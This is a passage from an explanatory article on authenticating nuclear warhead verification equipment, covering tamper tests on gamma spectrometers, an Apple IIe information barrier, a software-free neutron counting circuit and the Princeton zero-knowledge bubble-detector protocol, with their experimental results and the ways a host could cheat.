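The sum runs over all the channels. When two random counts differ only by chance, their squared difference is on average about equal to their sum, so each term and the whole statistic average about 1. A value far above 1 means the spectra differ by more than chance would explain. Vavrek and colleagues considered machine-learning methods for spotting anomalies, but thought a simple formula might be easier to negotiate into a treaty.

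### Two tampered detectors

The demonstration used a ten-centimetre (four-inch) cube of sodium iodide, which gives off a flash of light when a gamma ray strikes it, and a photomultiplier tube that turned the flashes into electrical pulses. A small Linux computer recorded the data. The source was caesium-137, a common laboratory material. Each series had 100 measurements, which lasted 30 seconds each in the first experiment. The random settings included the amplification and the pulse width, which is how long the electronics treat a signal as one event.

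In the first case, the tampering added about 10 percent to the counts, but only during the hour of the supposed treaty inspection. The inspector's random settings included the time on the computer's clock, which varied over three hours. The statistic rose above the alarm threshold of 2 in 38 of the 100 measurements, close to the expected third, since the trigger covered one of the three hours. When the researchers repeated the series on an untampered system, every value stayed below 2.

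The choice of three hours around the right time is less generous to the inspector than it looks, because a real inspector would know when the inspection was scheduled and could deliberately test that hour.

The second kind of tampering compared the total count with an expected value and added or removed counts to bring the two closer, which would make a hoax item with missing material look normal. The random settings pushed the totals well away from the expected value, so the tampering changed valid readings. This time 70 of the 100 measurements raised an alarm, at a threshold of 4. In one of them the count fell by 56 percent.

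This is good evidence that the method can find a trigger when the test conditions happen to include it. But the tampering was fairly crude. For simplicity, the researchers let the second version act on every measurement, whereas a careful host would restrict it to measurements that looked like the hoax.

### False alarms and drift

In the second experiment, the first comparison on the untampered system also exceeded the threshold, perhaps because the detector had just started up. The researchers had decided to raise an alarm if any single comparison exceeded the threshold, so they would have accused an honest host. Counting alarms would be more sensible, since one alarm in 100 comparisons is easy to tell from 70. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms become more likely as the number of measurements grows, and that a practical version must correct for this.

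Temperature is a more persistent problem. It changes the amplification of the photomultiplier tube, which stretches or squeezes the spectrum and moves counts into neighbouring channels. The researchers think this is probably why they needed a threshold of 4 in the second experiment. They describe their adjustments as somewhat ad hoc.

A rough calculation shows how allowing for drift makes tampering harder to detect. With 1,024 channels, chance alone would make the statistic vary by only about 0.04 around its average of 1, so a threshold of 1.2 would be ample if nothing else changed. If tampering raises the count in every channel by a fraction *d*, and the channels hold *λ* counts on average, the expected value of the statistic is about 1 + *d*²*λ*/(2 + *d*). For a 10 percent increase, it reaches 2 when *λ* is 210. A 5 percent increase at the same *λ* gives only 1.26, which would usually exceed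 a threshold of 1.2 but not a threshold of 2.

Counting for longer doesn't help distinguish tampering from drift, because the effects of both on the statistic grow with the number of counts. A host could therefore avoid detection by removing a little material from each of many warheads.

The demonstration kept drift small by running both series in the same laboratory within a few hours. In a real inspection, the two series might be weeks apart, and the instrument might cross a continent between them. Electronics that correct the amplification would help, but they add complexity and create more opportunities for tampering. Vavrek and colleagues suggest detectors that are less sensitive to their surroundings, such as cadmium zinc telluride.

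### Triggers that wait for weapon material

The main limit, which the researchers state themselves, is that a host could design the tampering to act only when the instrument detects plutonium or weapon-grade uranium. It would never act in a test with caesium, so both series would match and the inspector would conclude that the instrument had not been tampered with.

Inspectors could run both series with uranium and plutonium. Those from a nuclear-armed state could do this at home with their state's own material. Those from a state without nuclear weapons would probably have to use the host's samples in the host's building, and would need to record the first series there before the host had any private access to the instrument. Even then, unclassified plutonium samples may differ from a warhead in ways that a well-designed trigger could detect.

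The method also requires the inspector to get the instrument back. This was not a problem with New START's neutron counters, which recorded nothing secret, but the host will be reluctant to return a spectrometer that has measured a warhead. The inspector could instead repeat the series just before the treaty measurement, which Vavrek and colleagues already recommend to guard against tampering that erases itself afterwards. The host must then have no access to the instrument between the test and the measurement, so the inspector again relies on custody.

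An information barrier would remove most of the evidence. Vavrek and colleagues note that such barriers typically reduce a measurement to between one and six bits, whereas their own test had 1,024 channels to compare. If a light is green in both series, the inspector cannot tell whether the count behind it has changed by 10 percent, unless the sample was close to the threshold. Instruments like TRIS also have few or no settings, as a security feature, so the inspector can vary little.

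The test is therefore least suited to the instruments that most need authentication. It suits simpler inspector-supplied equipment with an open output better, and the researchers plan to try it next on the software of the CoCIM, the seal that the Quad took to Y-12.

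## Electronics simple enough to check

Random selection and before-and-after testing both work least well on modern chips, because laboratory examination and the tests may both miss an alteration. Two research groups have tried to do without such chips. In 2019 Kütt, at the University of Hamburg, and Glaser, at Princeton, described an information barrier that runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. In 2026 researchers at MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described a measuring circuit with no processor or software.

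### Why modern chips are so hard to inspect

To show that a chip contains nothing undeclared, an inspector has to examine all of it. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, describe imaging microchips at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Kowitt and colleagues, who built the 2026 circuit, understate what X-rays can do when they write that chip features about 50 nanometres across are much too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. But Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues add that such methods are too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale.

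In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology took just over ten hours to scan a patch of about 25 by 10 micrometres on a chip with fairly coarse wiring, 160 nanometres wide. At that rate, one machine would need more than 450 years to scan a chip one centimetre square. The researchers think that less than two hours would have given images of similar quality, but scanning the whole chip would still take up to 90 years. They also had to thin the chip until only six circuit layers remained, so it could hardly have gone back into an instrument.

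The inspector also needs a trusted drawing to compare the image with, but manufacturers often keep their designs secret. A simpler instrument eases both problems because a few large parts take less time to examine and anything that doesn't belong is easier to recognise.

### Processors in earlier barriers

Most designers of information barriers have praised simplicity, but Kütt and Glaser find that few achieved it. The table is based on their comparison. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose logic the user sets by loading a file.

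| Barrier | Processor | Word length | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET (Brookhaven, from the late 1980s) | Intel 186, FPGA | 16 bits | 6–25 MHz | Custom |
| AMS/IB (Los Alamos demonstration, 2000) | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 32 bits | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS, Windows |
| NG-AMS, its successor | x86 for the data, 8051 for the barrier | 32 and 8 bits | Not given; 12 MHz | Windows XP; custom |
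| TRIS | 586 | 32 bits | Not given | ROM-DOS |
| Next-generation TRIS | AMD 586, FPGA | 32 bits | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS |
| UK-Norway | ATmega2560 | 8 bits | 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX (2015) | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 32 bits | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II (2019) | MOS 6502 | 8 bits | 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM |

The machine that measured a pit at Los Alamos used five computers. Its successor had a very simple information barrier, but a computer running Windows XP supplied the data. The UK-Norway barrier was the simplest before 2019, and its circuit diagrams and software are public, but its processor is a modern chip.

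Kütt and Glaser's first attempt, the IBX (Information Barrier Experimental), had the fastest processor in the table. According to *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021), its digital approach was attractive because a fast digitiser turns the detector's pulse directly into a number, so the instrument needs no amplifier or pulse-shaping circuits. This left very few parts on the bench, but it moved the complexity into chips that nobody could examine, because the board's circuit and processor were proprietary. The team later said in a talk that the board was too complex to verify, according to Hackaday (2018).

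### An information barrier on an Apple IIe

The 6502 processor in the Apple IIe dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in today's processors. Its features measure 8 micrometres, about 160 times the size of the features that concern Kowitt and colleagues. Its original design documents are not available, but enthusiasts photographed the chip and worked out the complete circuit from the pictures. An American engineer used this work to build the MOnSter 6502, a working copy made from individual transistors and small transistor arrays on a 12-by-15-inch circuit board. Kütt and Glaser suggest that perhaps no other microprocessor is better understood at this level.

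Their prototype, the IBX II, uses the template method. It has a standard sodium-iodide detector, in which each gamma ray produces an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. The team designed two cards that plug into the computer's expansion slots. One supplies high voltage to the detector, and the other digitises the pulses.

A gamma ray of 3 MeV (3,000 keV) produces a pulse of about 10 volts. The card holds the peak voltage while a converter measures it, and the computer reads the result as one of 256 values, or channels, each about 12 keV wide. Handling one pulse takes about 50 microseconds, and the card cannot detect another during that time. At 2,000 counts a second, the rate Kütt and Glaser expect at one metre from a warhead, overlapping pulses affect about 9.5 percent of the counts.

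The computer then calibrates the spectrum to correct for the kind of drift that blurred the before-and-after comparisons by Vavrek and colleagues. Thorium-containing welding rods around the crystal emit gamma rays at 2,614 keV. The program finds the peak they produce and rescales the data so that the peak always falls in channel 226. A stored table corrects for smaller distortions, although exact energies hardly matter as long as the measurements are reproducible.

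Finally, the program merges the channels into twelve wide energy bins and compares them with the template from the reference item:

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)²/*T*

Here *M* is the item's count in a bin, *T* is the template's count in the same bin, and the sum runs over all twelve bins. If the two spectra differ only by chance, χ² should average about 12. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily chose 100 as the pass threshold for their tests and left the actual threshold to negotiators. The system ignores gamma rays below 150 keV because a container or a cheating host could easily block them.

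Each measurement stops after 262,144 counts, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate. This stopping rule leaks information through the counting time, the problem Tolk warned about. A version for real inspections could avoid this by always showing its result after the same interval. It would also have to omit the prototype's floppy disk drive, which stored spectra for later study.

### How well it told sources apart

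Kütt and Glaser refer to 450 measurements, apparently three sets of 150. In one set, they used sodium-22 and caesium-137 to compare the old computer with a modern detector system, and the two systems performed essentially the same. The sodium-iodide crystal limited how sharp the spectrum could be, so a faster computer would not have helped.

The other 300 measurements tested the pass-or-fail verdict. In half of them, a cobalt-60 source represented the reference item. In the other half, the team simulated a hoax by adding a weak signal from a caesium-137 source four times as far from the detector. The χ² values of the two groups were clearly distinct, and the pass mark lay between them.

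The team seems to have tested the template against the same 150 cobalt measurements used to build it. Because the template averages so many measurements, this makes the result look only slightly better than it should. The number of measurements is a bigger limitation, because even 150 correct results in a row would show only that the error rate is probably below about 2 percent.

The sources were also much easier to tell apart than a warhead and a good hoax. Caesium-137 adds a single peak at 662 keV, where cobalt-60 has none. At that energy the detector spreads a peak over about 45 keV, so it would merge many of the plutonium peaks that attribute instruments measure separately. The template method doesn't need separate peaks, but plutonium with the wrong isotopic ratio would be a harder test than an extra caesium source.

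Real warheads of the same type will differ in age and manufacture, whereas the cobalt source was the same throughout. If the formula uses all 262,144 counts, differences of about 2 percent in each bin would raise χ² above 100. Negotiators might have to raise the χ² limit to avoid failing real warheads, which would make it easier for a hoax to pass.

### What the processor's age rules out

Kütt and Glaser argue that old hardware deserves more trust partly because nobody making processors in the 1970s could have planned to subvert a warhead measurement that did not yet exist. They find it implausible that those processors contain an exploitable flaw that has gone unnoticed since. They also think the processors' limited computing power makes hidden software functions extremely difficult to add.

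If a 6502 really is old, its age removes most of the suspicion of its original manufacturer, but the inspector still has to rule out a later swap. The 6502 is still in production, and a host could put a new chip in an old case. With 50-nanometre features, a piece of silicon the size of the original could hold roughly 100 million transistors. An inspector has a good chance of catching such a swap. Fonseca and colleagues report that commercial X-ray scanners typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, fine enough for the 6502's 8-micrometre features. Kütt and Glaser plan to try comparing chips with the known design by X-ray microscopy, and also suggest confirming the age or origin of the parts directly.

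The argument from age does not apply to the two new cards. Every pulse passes through the converter on one of them, and a rigged converter could give false values for certain pulses before the data reached the 6502. The high-voltage supply is a purchased module, which Kütt and Glaser say they could replace with separate parts that are easier to examine.

The program's small size protects the inspector better than the computer's limited power does. A hidden trigger would need only a few instructions to turn the light green whenever one bin held a particular count. But the program takes up about 4,000 bytes and the team wrote it in assembly language, so an expert could realistically check every instruction. The inspector would also have to check the software in the computer's own memory chips. Kütt and Glaser are considering storing the program on punched cards, which a person could read by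 eye, or building a single-purpose computer with fewer parts.

### A circuit with no software

Kowitt and colleagues object that someone must still authenticate the software in a vintage computer. Their circuit has about 500 separate resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors, and nothing in it can be programmed. They call it analog, although it includes logic gates and a binary counter, which they also built from individual transistors.

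The circuit measures how strongly an object absorbs neutrons of particular energies. A generator produces 5,000 bursts of neutrons a second, and plastic slows the neutrons before they pass through the object to a detector two metres away. Faster neutrons arrive sooner, so a neutron's arrival time shows its energy. A neutron of mass *m* and energy *E* covers a distance *L* in time *t* = *L*/√(2*E*/*m*).

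Each isotope absorbs neutrons especially strongly at certain energies, called *resonances*. Uranium-235 has one at 8.8 electronvolts (eV). The formula gives these neutrons a travel time of about 49 microseconds, but the dip in the count appears at 56 microseconds. A uranium-238 dip is late by about the same amount, so the timing probably has a fixed offset.

The circuit counts neutrons only during an agreed time window. Kowitt and colleagues set the window for the resonance at 54 to 58 microseconds. They then counted again between 95 and 105 microseconds, where neither uranium isotope has a resonance. The ratio of the first rate to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 in the beam increases. A hoax made of a material that absorbs neutrons of all energies would reduce both rates, so it would not produce the right ratio.

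A capacitor acts as the clock. It discharges at each burst and then charges at a constant current, so its voltage rises in proportion to the time elapsed. Two comparators, circuits that switch at a chosen voltage, mark the start and end of the window. Adjustable resistors set those voltages. The operator can use an oscilloscope to place the window to within 10 nanoseconds, and then disconnects the oscilloscope.

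The detector's pulses go to an amplifier with a transistor that diverts them to ground whenever the counting window is closed. While the window is open, the pulses continue to a filter, which accepts only those with heights typical of neutrons and so rejects most pulses from gamma rays. The counter adds up the accepted pulses and shows the total in binary on 16 small lights. The operator times the measurement with a stopwatch.

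The inspector sees two counts and their durations instead of a red or green light, and can apply the agreed statistical test personally. A uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam keeps the counts from revealing the host's design. Showing the counts makes the instrument easier to test than an information barrier that displays only a verdict.

On the circuit board, pulses from outside the window reach only the amplifier's 15 components. The host can focus its leak checks on these, but should also consider the detector and its cable, which carry the full signal too.

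The adjustable resistors also need protection. Kowitt and colleagues moved a narrow window step by step across a resonance in tungsten, and the counts closely matched a spectrum from a digital recorder. They offer this as a more thorough way to check an item. But an inspector who could move the window freely could rebuild the spectrum that the circuit is meant to withhold. A host could use a screwdriver to move the window off the uranium-235 resonance before anyone measured the reference item, which would make a hoax look much more like the reference. Both sides would need to lock the settings and check them again after the measurement.

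### Enriched and depleted uranium

In the main test, a thin foil of uranium enriched to 91.7 percent uranium-235 represented both the reference item and an honest copy of it. A plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, represented a hoax.

| Date | Uranium | Ratio | Included in the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Enriched | 0.372 ± 0.024 | Yes |
| 2 September | Enriched | 0.366 ± 0.017 | Yes |
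| 3 September | Enriched | 0.388 ± 0.014 | No |
| 3 September | Depleted | 0.453 ± 0.019 | No |
| 3 September | Enriched | 0.390 ± 0.013 | No |
| 4 September | Enriched | 0.374 ± 0.010 | Yes |
| 4 September | Depleted | 0.482 ± 0.016 | Yes |

The combined ratio was 0.372 for enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium. The difference is six times its statistical uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A digital recorder gave similar ratios of 0.362 and 0.489. But the figure for depleted uranium comes from a single run.

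Kowitt and colleagues left out the data from 3 September because the neutron generator was unstable that day, with count rates varying by more than 15 percent between identical set-ups. The difference between the two materials was also smaller that day, at about three times its uncertainty. Pooling all seven runs, with the published uncertainties, still gives a difference of more than six times its uncertainty, so leaving out these runs did not create the result.

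The instability matters because the circuit counts one window at a time, so any change in the generator's output between the two counts alters the ratio. A host that controlled the generator could make the depleted uranium look enriched by increasing the output by 30 percent during the off-resonance count. An inspector might notice such a jump in the raw rate, but a subtler hoax would need a smaller one, which could pass for ordinary instability. The researchers propose counting in both windows at once, which would remove the problem as long as the generator's output changed only slowly.

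Enriched and depleted uranium are also about as different as two uranium samples can be. If a hoax shifted the ratio by only a tenth of the gap between them, detecting the shift at three times the uncertainty would take about 29 hours per item, assuming the generator stayed stable. This estimate is based on the precision of the best run on enriched uranium, which took about two hours. The samples were thin and flat, and the team has not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on hoaxes with the right material in the wrong shape.

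### Parts that remain unchecked

Kowitt and colleagues concede that someone could substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping. A transistor's plastic case is large enough to hide a small modern chip. But an X-ray or a destructive test could reveal the chip, and the inspector wouldn't need to work out what it does, because a simple transistor shouldn't contain one. The parts are also common and presumably cheap, so the parties could afford the large pools of copies that random selection requires.

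The researchers have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, its high-voltage supply, the cables or the connection to the neutron generator. They also have not settled where the parts should come from, how many to destroy in testing or how often to repeat the checks. As with the Apple IIe barrier, the equipment outside the circuit board gives a host many ways to cheat. For example, a rigged power supply could reduce the detector's sensitivity at a chosen moment, and the circuit would work correctly but count the wrong pulses.

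Kowitt and colleagues claim that their circuit is much easier to authenticate than a comparable digital system, which seems right for the board itself. Their comparison with vintage computers is less fair. They write that all digital platforms contain parts smaller than a micrometre that nobody can test individually, but this is not true of the original 6502. The inspector still has to check the software, though 4,000 bytes is manageable.

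### What each design gives up

Using an Apple IIe limits the detail and speed of the measurements. Twelve bins are enough to compare an item with a template, but the prototype could not measure isotopic ratios as the UK-Norway barrier does. Its theoretical limit is about 20,000 counts a second, but overlapping pulses would spoil the data at much lower rates. However, its owners can change the number, width and weight of the bins by editing the program, though both sides must check it again after each edit.

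The analog circuit is harder to adapt. Moving to another isotope means physically adjusting its components, and measuring several windows at once would require extra amplifiers, which would also have to be checked. The circuit records no spectrum, so if the parties dispute a result they can only repeat the measurement. For authentication, some of this inflexibility is an advantage, because nobody can change the circuit's behaviour by loading new software.

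In principle, a computer could also have parts as large as those in the analog circuit. The MOnSter 6502 is a processor built this way, but it runs at about a twentieth of the speed of the original 6502, too slowly to work in an Apple II. A purpose-built computer could use such a processor, but it would probably be limited to far fewer counts a second, and it would have several thousand parts to check instead of 500.

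After the measurement, a host that had examined every part of the analog circuit might let the inspector take the used board away and dismantle it. The board's only memory is the counter, whose total the inspector has already seen. The Apple IIe would be harder to release, because its memory has held both the item's full spectrum and the secret template.

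## The Princeton zero-knowledge protocol

Before working on the Apple IIe barrier, Glaser had looked for a way to avoid recording secret data at all. In 2012 he proposed one with Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, and Robert Goldston, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, described an inspection whose raw results the inspector could examine freely, because the data from a genuine warhead would reveal nothing about its design.

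### Marbles in two cups

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers invented these proofs in the 1980s for digital data. The Princeton group explained the idea with marbles in a paper for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014).

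Alice has two cups and claims that they hold the same number of marbles, but she wants to keep the number secret. Suppose it is 36. Out of sight, she puts 64 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob then tells her which cup to empty into which bucket and counts the marbles in each bucket. He finds 100 in both, as Alice had promised at the start.

If the cups really held 36 and 40 marbles, Alice could prepare buckets of 64 and 60 to bring each total to 100. Her trick works only if Bob pairs each cup with the bucket she meant for it. If he swaps the buckets, he counts 96 and 104. He chooses the pairing after she has filled the buckets, so he catches her half the time.

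Such a proof needs three properties. *Completeness* means an honest prover convinces the checker with high probability. *Soundness* means a dishonest prover fails with high probability, whatever tricks it tries. *Zero knowledge* means the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. Bob learns nothing else from counting to 100 twice, because he could have written down both numbers before the game.

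In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser point out that each side's protection depends on following the rules itself. If Alice cheats, she may give away her secret, and if Bob's choices are predictable, Alice may be able to fool him. They also distinguish *perfect* zero knowledge, where the results have exactly the same probabilities whatever the secret is, from *statistical* zero knowledge, where any differences are too small to detect. Warhead verification can achieve only the statistical kind, because no two warheads are exactly alike.

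### From marbles to neutrons

Glaser, Barak and Goldston published the full proposal in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A generator fires 14 MeV neutrons at a sealed container, and an array of detectors behind it counts how many get through at each point. The counts form a radiograph, similar to an X-ray image. It would reveal a great deal about a warhead, so the inspector never sees it. The host first exposes the detectors to the radiograph's complement, like a photographic negative, so that the two images cancel and leave an even grey.

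The detectors need no electronics. Each is a glass tube of gel containing microscopic droplets of liquid held above its boiling point. A fast neutron can make a droplet burst into a visible bubble that stays in place. Bubbles from successive exposures therefore accumulate in the tube, and nobody should be able to tell which came first. Gamma rays have no effect on the detector, and squeezing the gel turns the bubbles back into droplets.

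The procedure below is based on the one Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*.

1. The parties choose a reference item at random from a deployment site. The host brings it to the dismantlement building with the items to be checked, all in sealed containers.
2. Both sides agree on a total, normally the number of bubbles a tube would collect with nothing in the beam.
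3. The inspector announces which way the containers should face and where the tubes should stand.
4. In private, the host works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would add to each tube, using earlier measurements and computer simulations. It exposes the tube to neutrons until only that many are missing from the agreed total. This starting count is the *preload*. The host prepares one array for each item and hides the tubes under an opaque cover such as black tape.
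5. The inspector decides at random which array to use with which item.
6. The generator irradiates every item for the agreed dose.
7. Both sides count the bubbles. If all the items are genuine and the host has preloaded honestly, every tube should hold roughly the agreed total.

### The arithmetic of one pixel

Each tube acts as one pixel of the image. Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons at one position to produce 1,800. The host preloads the tube at that position with 3,200, and the measurement brings the total to 5,000.

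The total will rarely be exactly 5,000, because neutrons strike droplets at random. Such counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average. Here that is about 71, so if the host is honest, roughly two thirds of totals will fall between 4,929 and 5,071.

Suppose the host has removed some material, so that more neutrons get through and add 2,100 bubbles. The total is then about 5,300, which is 300 too many, or 4.2 standard deviations. If the host were honest, a pixel would deviate that far only about once in 45,000 measurements. Even across the 367 tubes in the array that the Princeton group simulated, the chance of such a false alarm is below one percent.

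A subtler hoax that adds 1,850 bubbles would make the count in this pixel only 0.7 standard deviations too high. The inspector could detect it by combining many pixels or by raising the agreed total. Quadrupling the total quadruples the excess but only doubles the noise.

### Why the preload must be noisy

If the host put exactly 3,200 bubbles in the tube, an inspector could work out the warhead's contribution from the variation in the totals. The average total would still be 5,000, but only the 1,800 bubbles from the warhead would vary at random, so the totals would have a standard deviation of 42 instead of 71. An inspector who had recorded that pixel for 100 warheads could square the measured standard deviation and get 1,800, give or take about 250. Repeating this for every pixel would reconstruct the radiograph.

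The solution is to let the preload vary as well. If the host gives the tube a dose of neutrons that produces 3,200 bubbles on average, the preload has its own Poisson noise. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total has a mean and variance of 3,200 + 1,800 = 5,000. Every pixel then has the same average and the same spread, whatever was in front of it. The host must not correct a tube that comes out at 3,150, because correcting the preloads would remove the noise that protects the host's information.

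### The odds of cheating

If a reference item adds 1,800 bubbles to the pixel and a hoax adds 2,100, the host has to preload one array with 3,200 bubbles and the other with 2,900 to get both items past the inspector. Both totals come to 5,000 if the inspector pairs the arrays with the items as the host hopes. Otherwise, the reference item gives 4,700 and the hoax gives 5,300.

The false preload therefore goes undetected in one round with probability 1/2. If the host prepares fresh arrays for each round and the inspector chooses independently every time, the false preload goes undetected through *r* rounds with probability (1/2)^*r*. For five rounds, this is 1/32, or about 3 percent.

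Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, describe this as 95 percent confidence after the fifth round. The figure is the chance of catching a host that cheats, not the probability that the item is genuine. An inspector who initially thought a hoax was 50 percent likely should lower that estimate to 3 percent after five passes, and one who started at 10 percent should lower it to about 0.3 percent.

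Checking many items together is quicker. Philippe, Barak and Glaser give the example of 25 declared items and a reference item, for which the host prepares 26 arrays. If one item is a hoax with its own matching array, the inspector has a 1 in 26 chance of pairing the hoax with that array, and so a 96 percent chance of exposing it.

This offers limited reassurance, because a host that replaced all 25 items would run the same risk. It would prepare 25 arrays to match the hoaxes and one to match the reference item, and would succeed if the inspector happened to give that one array to the reference item. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues derive the general rule in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). If *s* of *n* items are hoaxes with matching preloads, the host's chance of success is one divided by the number of ways to choose *s* items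 from *n*. This chance is highest, at 1/*n*, when *s* is 1 or *n* − 1. They therefore assume that a cheating host will replace everything except the reference item.

The chance of picking the one rigged copy of an instrument was also 1/*n*, but lowering it meant building more instruments. Here the parties can lower the host's chance of cheating undetected by repeating the test with fresh preloads. Measurement error can raise that chance. If a mismatched array has a probability *β* of passing by chance, the host's overall chance in one round is at most 1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*), which is 19 percent with ten items and *β* = 0.1.

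A host could also preload every array identically, halfway between the two values, so that the inspector's random choice would make no difference. In the example, preloading 3,050 bubbles in each tube would give totals of 4,850 for the reference item and 5,150 for the hoax, each only 2.1 standard deviations from 5,000. Philippe and colleagues rely on retesting to catch this. Summed over four rounds, the single pixel's count would be 4.2 standard deviations off, and the other pixels would add further evidence.

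### Why the host should preload honestly

An honest host wants its warheads to pass, and only a correct preload makes that likely. A host that cheats also risks revealing its secrets. If it presents a hoax to an array preloaded for the real warhead, the two images do not cancel, and the remaining image shows how the two objects differ. An inspector who knew or guessed what the hoax contained could then work out the warhead's radiograph. Glaser described this as a built-in deterrent in an interview with Davinroy, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, arguing that a host might get away with cheating once but would eventually be exposed and give away its secret.

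The deterrent is strongest for modern weapons whose design the other side does not know. It would matter less to a state that was dismantling an old type and cared more about keeping a hidden stockpile than keeping the design secret.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories suggested that a host might also want to fail, recalling that Saddam Hussein said he had wanted his neighbours to believe he had nuclear weapons. Such a host could fail without revealing anything, for example by adding 300 extra bubbles to every tube, which would produce an even grey at the wrong level. The protocol therefore discourages hosts from passing off hoaxes much more than from deliberately causing confusion.

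### Simulations of missing and substituted material

The group first tested the idea in computer simulations. In 2012 it modelled a simplified plutonium pit in a steel drum and found that removing 800 grams of plutonium left a visible difference. Later simulations used the British Test Object, an unclassified ball 18.9 cm across that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. It has concentric shells of polystyrene, tungsten (7.75 kg), aluminium, graphite and steel.

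Replacing all the tungsten with lead was easy to detect. With an agreed total of 1,000 bubbles, Glaser and colleagues needed only 60 to 65 tubes to have less than a 1 percent chance of missing the switch. They set the alarm so that 5 percent of genuine items would fail and need retesting.

For the *Nature* paper, the group raised the total to 5,000 bubbles and also removed a 543-gram piece of the outer tungsten ring, 7 percent of the metal. The paper reports a high degree of discrimination in its scenarios. Filling such a gap with lead disguises it better, since lead also blocks neutrons. The group's 2014 conference paper estimates that detecting the lead 95 percent of the time could take 32,000 bubbles. It calls the estimate conservative because it does not include detectors at the sides, which would pick up scattered and fission neutrons.

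The side detectors matter because a host could also replace one isotope with another. According to the conference paper, replacing uranium-235 with uranium-238 in a weapon component would roughly halve the rate of fissions that the 14 MeV neutrons induce. Replacing weapon-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium would have little effect on the fissions that the beam causes directly but would greatly increase spontaneous fission, which the side detectors could count with the generator off.

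Glaser and Goldston also simulated an interrogation with much slower neutrons, at around 300 keV. They reduced the share of plutonium-239 in an 8 cm plutonium test sphere from 93.7 to 81.2 percent. The measurement supplied about 1,540 of the agreed total of 10,000 bubbles. The radiograph of a plain sphere has almost no structure, but the number of neutrons is still secret, so the preload has to hide it too.

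### Steel and aluminium cubes

The first real test was much simpler. In *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium on a three-by-three grid at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Steel blocked 44 percent of the neutrons, and the same thickness of aluminium blocked 27 percent. Seven tubes stood in a row behind the cubes, so the image was a single line of seven pixels.

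The team began with an agreed total of only 154 bubbles. Four genuine arrangements gave flat results, and the team could easily spot a mirror-image arrangement or an added or removed steel cube. When it replaced one steel cube with aluminium, single measurements were sometimes unclear, so it had to average five.

In the version published in 2016, the team hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and repeated each measurement ten times. Each exposure with nothing in the beam produced about 120 bubbles in roughly four minutes, and the ten together brought the agreed total to 1,191. The test statistic was:

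*T* = Σ (*C* − *N*)²/(2*N* + *R*)

Here *C* is a tube's final count, *N* is the agreed total, *R* is the count the reference item alone produces in that tube, and the sum runs over the seven tubes. For a genuine item, *T* should average about 7.

| Cubes under the hood | *T* | Chance that a genuine item scores this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference item | 6.6 | 47 percent |
| Mirror image | 453 | Practically zero |
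| One steel cube added | 133 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3 percent |

The last result is suggestive but not conclusive, and Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or more measurements for changes of that size. Much of the difficulty came from calibration. Ideally, the noise in a total of *N* bubbles has variance *N*, but uncertainty about the tubes' sensitivity added another *N*, and uncertainty in the reference radiograph added *R*. Their figures imply that *R* averaged about 580, so the variance was two and a half times the ideal. By a rough estimate, removing the extra noise would raise the score for the aluminium swap to about 34, which a genuine item would reach less than once in 10,000 tests.

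Better calibration is also necessary for secrecy. The formula for *T* includes *R*, which the host must hide, so an inspector could not use the formula in a real inspection. Both sides can divide by *N* instead and still have a fair test only if the calibration is nearly perfect.

The experiment is good evidence that preloaded tubes can cancel an image and reveal a fairly large change, but it covers only part of the protocol. The team used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, and it always gave the hoaxes the reference item's preload instead of having an inspector assign arrays at random. Counting was harder than in the marble example because some bubbles hid others in the photographs, and the team had to correct for the hidden ones.

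The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory then began developing an experiment on nuclear materials with the same shape but different isotopes. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have combined an interactive zero-knowledge protocol with deep learning, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026).

### What the inspector still has to trust

On 3 September 2014, Sandia gathered specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control for a tabletop exercise on the *Nature* paper. MacArthur, who attended from Los Alamos, had already taken part in an exercise in which the Princeton group invited critics to attack its idea. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) set out the conclusions in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*.

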